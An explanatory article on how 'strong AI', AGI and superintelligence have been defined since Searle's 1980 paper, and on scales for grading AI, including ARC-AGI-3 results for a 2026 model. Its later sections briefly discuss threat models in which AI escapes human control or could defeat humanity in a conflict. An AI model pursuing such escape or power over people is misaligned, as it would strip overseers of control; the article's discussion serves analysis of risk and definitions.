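# Definitions of strong AI and how they shape disagreements about AI safety

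## What "strong AI" has meant since 1980

"Strong AI" has at least three meanings. The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980 for the claim that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. By the early 2000s, some writers on technology were using it for a machine with the full range of human abilities. A third, looser use covers machines that far surpass humanity and improve their own design. Someone who asks whether strong AI is possible, near, or dangerous may mean any of the three, and evidence that settles the question for one meaning may not settle it for the others.

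### A claim about minds

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished two views of what computer simulations of human thinking can teach psychology. Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for stating hypotheses precisely and testing them. Strong AI is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. Searle had no objection to weak AI, which he also called "cautious" AI. This synonym shows that "strong" and "weak" describe how bold a claim is, and both claims are about the same machine.

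Searle's example was a group of programs, developed by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader knows that he did not. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they held a representation of the kind of thing people know about restaurants. According to Searle, supporters of strong AI concluded that the machine understood the story.

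Searle replied by imagining himself doing the program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols to other symbols by shape alone and for handing certain symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either, and running a program therefore cannot be enough for understanding.

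Some researchers answered that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and scratch paper, does understand Chinese. Searle told them to suppose that the man memorises the rules and works outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. This argument assumes that a man cannot contain a system that understands something he does not, which a defender of the systems reply can deny. Searle considered this denial and thought it absurd, but that does not refute it.

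Who is right about the Chinese room hardly matters to the question of danger, because both sides grant that the room's answers are perfect. If the questions asked how to break into a hospital's computer network, the instructions would work equally well whether or not anything in the room understood them, so a mindless system could do enormous harm. A system with a mind could also pose little danger. Searle thought that an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours would think, and that people reasonably credit dogs with mental states. An artificial dog brain would then have a mind, but only about as much power over human affairs as a dog has.

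Searle's sense of strong AI bears on moral status, which is whether a thing's own interests count when people decide what to do with it. On most views, a system that can suffer has interests and a system with no mental life has none, whatever its abilities. If Searle's argument works, running a certain program is never by itself a reason to think that a system has a mind. But the argument concerns understanding, and a creature might feel pain without understanding any language, so the argument does not settle the moral question. Searle also conceded that people who met a robot that behaved just like a person would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, until they learned how it worked. People already mix questions about ability with questions about consciousness. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas,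 a vice president at Google, as observing that many people who now speak of artificial general intelligence are asking whether a system is conscious or has a soul. Answering that question would change what people owe the system but would not help them determine what it can do.

### From minds to abilities

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the second meaning of the phrase. *Long Live AI* (2005), a magazine essay reproduced by The Kurzweil Library, uses "strong" AI to mean machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence, and treats the obstacles to it as engineering problems. Kurzweil estimated that a functional equivalent of all the brain's regions would need about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, a hundred times what IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer then managed. He expected that much computing to cost $1,000 by around 2020. The remaining problem was the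 algorithms, which he hoped to learn by reverse-engineering the brain. Searle had considered a similar machine, one that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, and had denied that it would understand anything. If Searle is right, Kurzweil's success would produce strong AI only in the second sense.

In *Against Strong AI*, a short polemic against the phrase, Tyler guesses that the meaning of "strong AI" changed because outsiders overheard experts arguing about the strong and weak hypotheses and thought the adjectives described the machines. Tyler offers no evidence for this, though the mistake is easy to make. The meaning of "weak AI" changed too. The Open University's free course *Machines, minds and computers* quotes Searle's definition correctly, but then sums up weak AI as a practical programme for building systems with intelligent behaviour, probably of quite narrow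 scope. Searle's weak AI was a view about how to study minds and did not involve narrow scope.

The people who popularised "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) did so partly to avoid this confusion. In about 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on how to build powerful AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too provocative because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense", as he says in MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he gives two reasons for not using Kurzweil's term, "strong AI". First, its opposite, "weak AI", needlessly insulted the builders of existing systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Second, philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis Searle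 attacked. Goertzel misstates that thesis as the idea that a system which behaves as if it has a mind should be assumed to have one. Searle's target was the claim that the right program makes a mind, which he carefully distinguished from inferences based on behaviour. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the term caught on. Goertzel has doubts about all three words, and concedes that no real system is totally general, though some are more general than others.

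*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, contains the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence". It defines such systems as ones that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They need not resemble the brain, and Gubrud adds that "they do not have to be 'conscious'". The definition is concerned with whether the systems can replace people, and it sets aside the question of whether they have minds, which was central to Searle's definition of strong AI in 1980.

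Another rival term, "human-level AI", makes human ability the standard. It was used by John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, and by the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who proposed in 2005 to judge machines by whether they could do the jobs people are paid to do. McCarthy's preference for the term fits his view, which exasperated Searle, that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. For anyone who accepts that view, having a mind is not a milestone for machines, so progress has to be measured by ability.

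The new vocabulary caused problems too. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says "AGI" appealed to researchers who felt that colleagues were training computers to master single tasks, such as chess, and had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, heard the term as "a pejorative". She thought it arbitrarily split the field into people doing meaningful work towards a machine that could do everything and people wasting their time on smaller aims. She also points out that many of those smaller aims, including game-playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence. Her criticism is fair, since "general" carried some of the same insult that Goertzel had dropped "weak"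 to avoid.

### The steps from narrow to self-improving systems

Kurzweil's own term for the opposite of strong AI was "narrow" AI. *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes him as defining it as AI that equals or exceeds people "for specific tasks", such as routing e-mail, diagnosing heart disease or landing an aircraft. Writers on AI commonly place four further steps above narrow AI.

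| Term | Meaning | Example | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Competent in one domain or a few, however well it performs there | Deep Blue playing chess | Exists |
| Artificial general intelligence | Competent across most cognitive tasks | One system that drafts a contract, finds the fault in a program and plans a school lesson | Disputed: the breadth exists, but critics deny that it amounts to general intelligence |
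| Human-level AI | As able as people across the range of their intellectual work | A system that could take over any desk job in a company | Disputed |
| Superintelligence | Far better than people in virtually all cognitive domains | A system that outdoes every laboratory in every science | Hypothetical |
| Recursively self-improving AI | Does the research that produces a more capable successor, which then does it better | A system that designs its successor without human engineers | Partly real: models do some of this work under human direction; the unaided loop is hypothetical |

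The second row is in dispute because people apply different tests to the same systems. OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent when it released its Astra model on 3 September 2026. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas dates the arrival years earlier, to the first large language models. He argues that predicting the next word of a text, which is how these models learn, requires so much knowledge of the world that a system trained to do it can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. Joscha Bach, an early member of the AGI community, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Goertzel has used Astra and says it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and lacks a creative spark. None of them denies that the models can handle a wide range of tasks.

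The meaning of "human level" has also shifted. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Mitchell told Scientific American that as robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks, and the standard became what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

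"Ladder" is a slightly misleading picture of these terms. Generality, the breadth of tasks a system can handle, varies independently of how well it does each one. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, as Musser notes, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Several groups have proposed numerical scales that grade the two separately. AI development also may not pause at the human level. Gubrud argued that a computer that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, since the machine does not tire, has direct access to fast calculation and databases, and can be copied without twenty years of schooling. He expected real systems to develop unevenly and to bypass human equivalence altogether. Self-improvement is a process rather than a fixed level of ability, so it could begin well before superintelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good argued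 in 1965 that it would end in an "intelligence explosion".

### Four families of definition

These five terms are a small sample. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and divides them into four families. The first defines a system by its form, meaning what kind of thing it is and what it can do in general; AGI and superintelligence belong here. The second defines it by the path of development that is supposed to lead to it, which for Kurzweil is reverse-engineering the brain. The third defines it by its effect on society. "Transformative AI", for example, is AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, however it works internally. The fourth defines it by particular hazardous capabilities, such as skill at cyber attack,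 which a system can have without being general.

For Maas, the choice among them depends on the purpose of the person choosing. Engineers who want to build advanced AI need a description of the system or of how to build it, people who study its consequences need terms for its effects and risks, and regulators need a definition that a court can apply. A poor choice can undermine regulation. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept overtaking it, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade while the controls became steadily less effective. Maas also cites research which found that AI researchers tend to define AI by technical function, while policymakers tend to define it by its likeness to human performance, which may incline policymakers to focus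 on future threats.

A group's definition of AGI therefore bears on its safety agenda, meaning the dangers it puts first and the research or policy it pursues against them. Gubrud's 1997 paper defined AGI by its capacity to replace people in industry and war, so the danger he put first was a fully automated military machine that rival states would race to build and might feel compelled to use before the other side did. He knew the argument that machines would escape human control, but found it less frightening than a superior technology at war with itself. He proposed restraining armies through arms control: a treaty against weapons in orbit, intrusive inspection and, eventually, a shared system of international security. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, instead draws the line between narrow-purpose and general-purpose AI, and he is alarmed by the prospect of systems that match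 and exceed people across many cognitive domains. He wants humanity to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and build something else, and his proposals would restrain the companies that train the models.

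## How the strength of an AI system is graded

Anyone who wants to treat general-purpose AI differently from narrow AI, as Aguirre does, needs a way to tell them apart. Breadth and skill vary independently, so whether a pocket calculator or an early chatbot is the stronger system depends on how much weight each quality gets. Agüera y Arcas cares mainly about breadth. Musser recounts that in a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford based their case for AGI on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Other researchers have devised scales that also account for skill, but they disagree about what to measure and how to combine uneven scores into one verdict.

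### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", worked with the AI researcher Marcus Hutter on a definition of intelligence that would fit any machine or animal. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared psychologists' definitions and found that most describe an individual achieving a goal in surroundings that can't be fully predicted. They summed up intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

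To define intelligence precisely, Legg and Hutter described an agent that sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how well the agent is doing. Rewards let a tester set a goal without explaining it in words, much as a trainer teaches a dog with treats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will work this out after several rounds and change its guess.

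An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its results over all such environments, with the simpler ones counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward has a finite limit.
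- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter explain in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that they could not weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many, with no upper limit on their complexity. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that giving simpler environments more weight also encourages agents to follow Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

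Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others gets 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.6 in all three gets 0.6 × 0.875, or 0.525, and so ranks slightly higher. If the generalist earned 0.55 in each, it would get only 0.481 and rank below the specialist. A specialist that had mastered only the most complex environment would get 0.125. The formula therefore rewards breadth, but an agent's rank also depends heavily on which environments it does well in.

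Nobody can calculate the real sum, because $K$ is not computable in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one that simulates an environment means ruling out every shorter program, and some of those may run forever. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine which programs will stop, a result known as the halting problem. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as one of the definition's two major limitations. The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, which makes a large difference when programs are as short as those in the toy case. Hutter's AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, is also impossible to build exactly. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing $K$ with a measure that a computer can calculate, but the scale would still have no threshold for human-level intelligence, so it could be used to rank two agents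 but not to determine whether either is an AGI.

The definition also assumes an agent pursuing a goal. Legg and Hutter conceded that something might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having an objective, but they thought such intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". People who worry that capable machines will pursue their own goals and people who doubt it can therefore both object to this definition.

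### Skill and the speed of learning

Legg and Hutter also considered whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do more, but the child may learn faster. They gave more weight to the ability to learn, and their formula partly reflects this, since an agent that learns slowly collects less reward while it learns. But the formula doesn't adjust for what the agent's builders put into it beforehand, so a machine built with the right answers for every simple environment gets full marks without learning anything.

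The AI researcher François Chollet built his measure around this problem. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) summarises Chollet's position as a refusal to measure performance. Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. Two students may get equal marks on a Latin exam, but if one studied for a term and the other spent ten years with the same textbook, the first learned more efficiently. This distinction is especially important for language models because they train on so much text that a good answer may reflect practice on very similar questions.

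Chollet's ARC tests are meant to remove the advantage of practice by using puzzles that the solver cannot have seen. The early versions show a few worked examples of a pattern and ask for the next case. People find these puzzles easy, but Aguilera Briones reports that the best competition entry of 2025 solved only 24% of the private problems in that year's version. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 analysis by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

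ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions used by the players who finished it, and an AI system loses marks for using more. A system that wins by trying everything will therefore score badly, even if it always wins.

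The human baseline is more demanding than it sounds because it leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester would score about 48%. Both can be true, because people who finish a game still lose points for wasted moves. OpenAI has an interest in making the human score look low, but its estimate is a reason not to read 100% as the level of an ordinary person.

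### The "Levels of AGI" grid

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades breadth and skill separately. It classes a system as narrow or general and places it at one of six levels of skill. Level 0 is for systems with no AI. A system at Level 1, "Emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" systems the 90th and "Virtuoso" systems the 99th, while "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a Virtuoso narrow system, and the early versions of ChatGPT were Emerging general systems.

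The scale measures performance, regardless of how the system achieves it. A system's grade doesn't depend on whether it understands anything, which was Searle's question, or on how much practice it needed, which was Chollet's. Level 1 compares the system with an unskilled person, while the levels from 2 upward compare it with people who have the skill in question. A system that translates Portuguese better than someone who speaks no Portuguese has met the first standard, but it may be very far from the second. This helps explain why systems reached the first general level quickly while none reached the next. According to Aguilera Briones, *Levels of AGI* describes "Competent AGI" as closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that the systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging".

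Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid grades performance in fine steps but generality only as yes or no. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats this criticism. They propose five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered and how varied those are. An agent at the fourth level can operate across most human cognitive domains. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) instead adds a category for systems that are broadly capable but expert only in certain fields. Medical models such as Med-Gemini are early examples. Either change would better describe today's models, which are neither narrow nor equally good at everything.

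Placing a system on the grid is also difficult in practice, because nobody can tell whether it reaches the median of skilled adults on "most tasks" until someone lists the tasks and tests skilled adults on them. Google DeepMind, which created the grid, returned to this problem three years later in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). It says existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, and it proposes a taxonomy of the mental abilities an AGI would have to match. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on GPT-6, lists ten of them, including attention, learning, social cognition and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. According to the same commentary, DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities it thought existing tests covered worst.

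### Ten domains of ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies the tasks used to grade an AI. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The grade covers ten broad abilities, each weighted at 10%, adapted from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together from person to person. The table shows how GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) scored.

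| Domain, out of 10% | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem with dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with limited flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Say whether two sequences of notes are the same | 2% | 4% |
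| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Trace the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

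GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so although it could do calculus, it could not remember a shopping list from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI and compare it to amnesia. Companies work around it by giving models very large context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so that a programmer can paste in a whole codebase each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, partly because large context windows would fail on work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience. Someone who follows Morris and colleagues might answer that a workaround is as good as the ability it replaces as long as the system still performs well.

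Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge limits in their ten-domain score. It leaves out physical skills, its examples are in English, and grading relies on human judgment, so two graders could reach different totals. Weighting the domains equally is also a choice. Full marks require mastery of all ten domains, and a college degree is not enough, so a fair number of graduates would presumably fall short of AGI. The score measures a person's mental abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from the ability to replace workers, the basis of OpenAI's definition.

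### Average, minimum and pass count

The total of 57% is an average, and an average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Other ways of combining the same ten scores give other verdicts. Expressing each domain as a percentage of its own maximum, so that GPT-5 gets 100% for mathematics and 40% for working memory, produces these results:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | What it suggests about GPT-5 |
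|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the domains | 27% | 57% | More than halfway to AGI |
| Weakest domain | 0% | 0% | No progress since GPT-4 |
| Domains at 50% or above | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Falls just short of "most" |
| Domains at 40% or above | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Comfortably passes "most" |

Lowering the pass mark from 50% to 40% adds three domains to the number GPT-5 passes, although GPT-5 itself has not changed. Pass counts are nevertheless common. The definition of "Competent AGI" includes one in the phrase "most tasks". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes another, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who set ten very different tasks and would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus was also one of many contributors to *A Definition of AGI*, which uses an average.

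Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replied directly to the choice of an average. He argues that a mind with no long-term memory is not general however good its mathematics, and that the score should fall accordingly. His tool is the generalised mean, a formula with an adjustable exponent $p$ that controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses:

$$\text{AGI}_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

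Each $s_i$ is the score in one of $n$ domains. With $p=1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the $n$th root. At $p=-1$, it becomes the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest domain score. Fourati gives GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58% (one point above its total in *A Definition of AGI*), a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0%. He then averages the formula's results over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

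The 16% is doubtful because it depends on an arbitrary choice. A geometric mean is calculated from the product of the scores, so it is zero if any score is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence, and the result depends on how tiny that number is. His combined score of 24% is partly arbitrary for the same reason. The harsher formulas are also very sensitive to a single low score. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in its memory storage score, which has risen from 0 to 30%. On the scores in the table above, that change would raise the ordinary average from 57% to 60% but the geometric mean from 0 to about 54%.

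Fourati argues for strict grading by pointing to human psychology. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and a severe deficit in one usually impairs the rest. Human profiles are therefore seldom extreme, so psychologists can usually average human scores without much harm. AI profiles are extreme, and it is an open question whether a missing ability holds a machine back as it would a person. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's strict score of 24% is closer than its average of 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC test, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since percentages on unrelated tests can be close by coincidence.

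The choice of rule should depend on what the grade is for. A firm that wants contracts translated can ignore a system's musical judgment, and a zero for memory matters little because the system can start each contract afresh. A firm that wants the same system to run a department for a year has to look at its weakest domain. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a single total can mislead, and give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage. They recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores beside the total, which seems wiser than looking for a better formula.

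### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, the field's scientific association, noted that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Huang's opinion can't have rested on Astra's results, because Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that he had already said AGI was here in the spring, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

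ARC Prize measured Astra's score on that test as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. The standard one is the same for every company's models, and with it Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. With the adapter, Astra also kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and it could compress a long history into a summary when space ran out. Memory made much more difference than reasoning effort. On its lowest reasoning setting above "none", Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter.

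In July, OpenAI had argued for such a change in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Under the official conditions, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again, and its oldest moves disappeared once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI considers the adapter more realistic because its products already work this way. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to allow a fair comparison between companies, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too.

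The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. With the adapter and on its highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it now accepts that this was wrong. The standard harness is the right one for comparing Astra with earlier models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that a widely repeated jump from 7.8% to 99.9%, which TNW had itself printed, came from confusing the two setups. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

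ARC Prize nonetheless declined to call Astra an AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on the day of the launch, Marcus called the system impressive but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks. Live Science's later article, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, reports a harsher view among independent researchers, that the record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. This is an unconvincing explanation of the gap on ARC-AGI-3, since the difference between the two harnesses was how much the model could remember.

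Here is how Astra stands against the definitions and scales discussed so far:

| Definition or scale | Requirement | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Does things nobody directly trained it to do | Meets it, as the models of 2023 did |
| "Emerging AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Equals an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks | Meets it, as the models of 2024 did |
| ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter | Matches the human baseline for efficiency | Meets it on 96% of levels |
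| ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness | Solves the games with only its own notes | Falls short, at 62.7% |
| ARC Prize's definition of AGI | Acquires any human skill as efficiently as people do | Lacks data outside the games |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Equals the median skilled adult on most tasks | Lacks data: no broad comparison with skilled adults |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten domains | Lacks data: no known score for Astra |
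| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Lacks data: scores on sample tasks only |
| Universal intelligence | None: the scale has no threshold | Nobody can compute it |

The evidence has gaps partly because of what companies choose to test. OpenAI published many scores for Astra, including 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 41.4% on a test of automating office workflows, the latter reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Neither figure shows how the median accountant or engineer would do on the same tasks, a comparison that "Competent AGI" requires. The AGI Society could offer only evidence from earlier GPT models for the first two tests on its own proposed list, Turing's imitation game and a test of originality called the Lovelace Test. A score on the ten domains would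 be especially informative about memory. Astra might do well there if graders counted the adapter's summaries as memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably class them as another workaround.

Aguilera Briones had done a similar exercise with evidence from 2024 and 2025, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was supported only by a definition based on task performance, and not by those based on levels, psychological testing or learning efficiency. The economic evidence was inconclusive. One person did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration than a finding. Still, Astra has changed the debate most on learning efficiency, because that was the sceptics' strongest argument in 2025.

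It is also somewhat unclear which system people are grading. Within days of the claims about AGI, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Many readers probably credited Astra, but according to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra helped formalise and verify it. The AGI Society objects to crediting one system with the combined abilities of several. A grade for "OpenAI's AI" might well be higher than a grade for Astra, but it would apply to the company's collection of models.

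OpenAI's leaders disagreed about whether the company had reached AGI. Huxiu reports that, within about ten days, Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era, the research chief, Mark Chen, estimated that the company was 80% of the way there, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

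Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He may be right, but such failures count against calling Astra AGI only if a system is graded by its weakest ability. Brockman pointed to how quickly Astra works through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, which supports calling it AGI only if strengths can outweigh such failures. The two men could therefore agree on what Astra can and cannot do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

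## Strength as the ability to outmatch humanity: the superintelligence view

The people who worry most about superintelligence ask whether an AI system could defeat humanity in a conflict, and care little about whether Astra deserves the name AGI. A system might be able to defeat humanity while still failing at things an eight-year-old can do, and matching the median worker at every desk job might not be enough.

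The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this concern its standard vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes him as leaving open how such an intellect works and whether it has conscious experience. In an endnote, Bostrom disagrees with Searle and says that a machine could have genuine understanding, but that this seems irrelevant to his concerns.

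Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A simulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. On this account, a machine could qualify without having any thought beyond human reach, since enough copies of a good engineer, working fast enough, might be sufficient. Aguirre imagines something similar in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*. His bare minimum is a large number of systems, each better than the top human experts and running at 100 times human speed. He compares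 dealing with them to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation.

### Grades of relative ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a stricter definition. In *Superintelligent* (2016), he requires a system to either outperform all humans by a significant margin or perform perfectly in each cognitive domain. He allows for perfect performance because some domains leave no room for a margin. For example, a machine can play noughts and crosses without mistakes, but it can't beat a careful person.

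A companion page, *relative ability*, divides the scale more finely. It compares a machine with its own programmers or operators, and nearly all its examples come from board games.

| Grade | Meaning | Example | What it means for the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly below human | Can do nothing its operators can't | Chess programs in 1966, against a master | They can expect no surprising tactics |
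| Below human | Weaker overall, with some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master | A tactic may surprise them, but the result won't |
| Par-human | Wins some and loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur | They can't rely on winning a contest |
| High-human | Performs like exceptionally able people | Chess programs just before 1996 | It will probably notice the strategies they notice |
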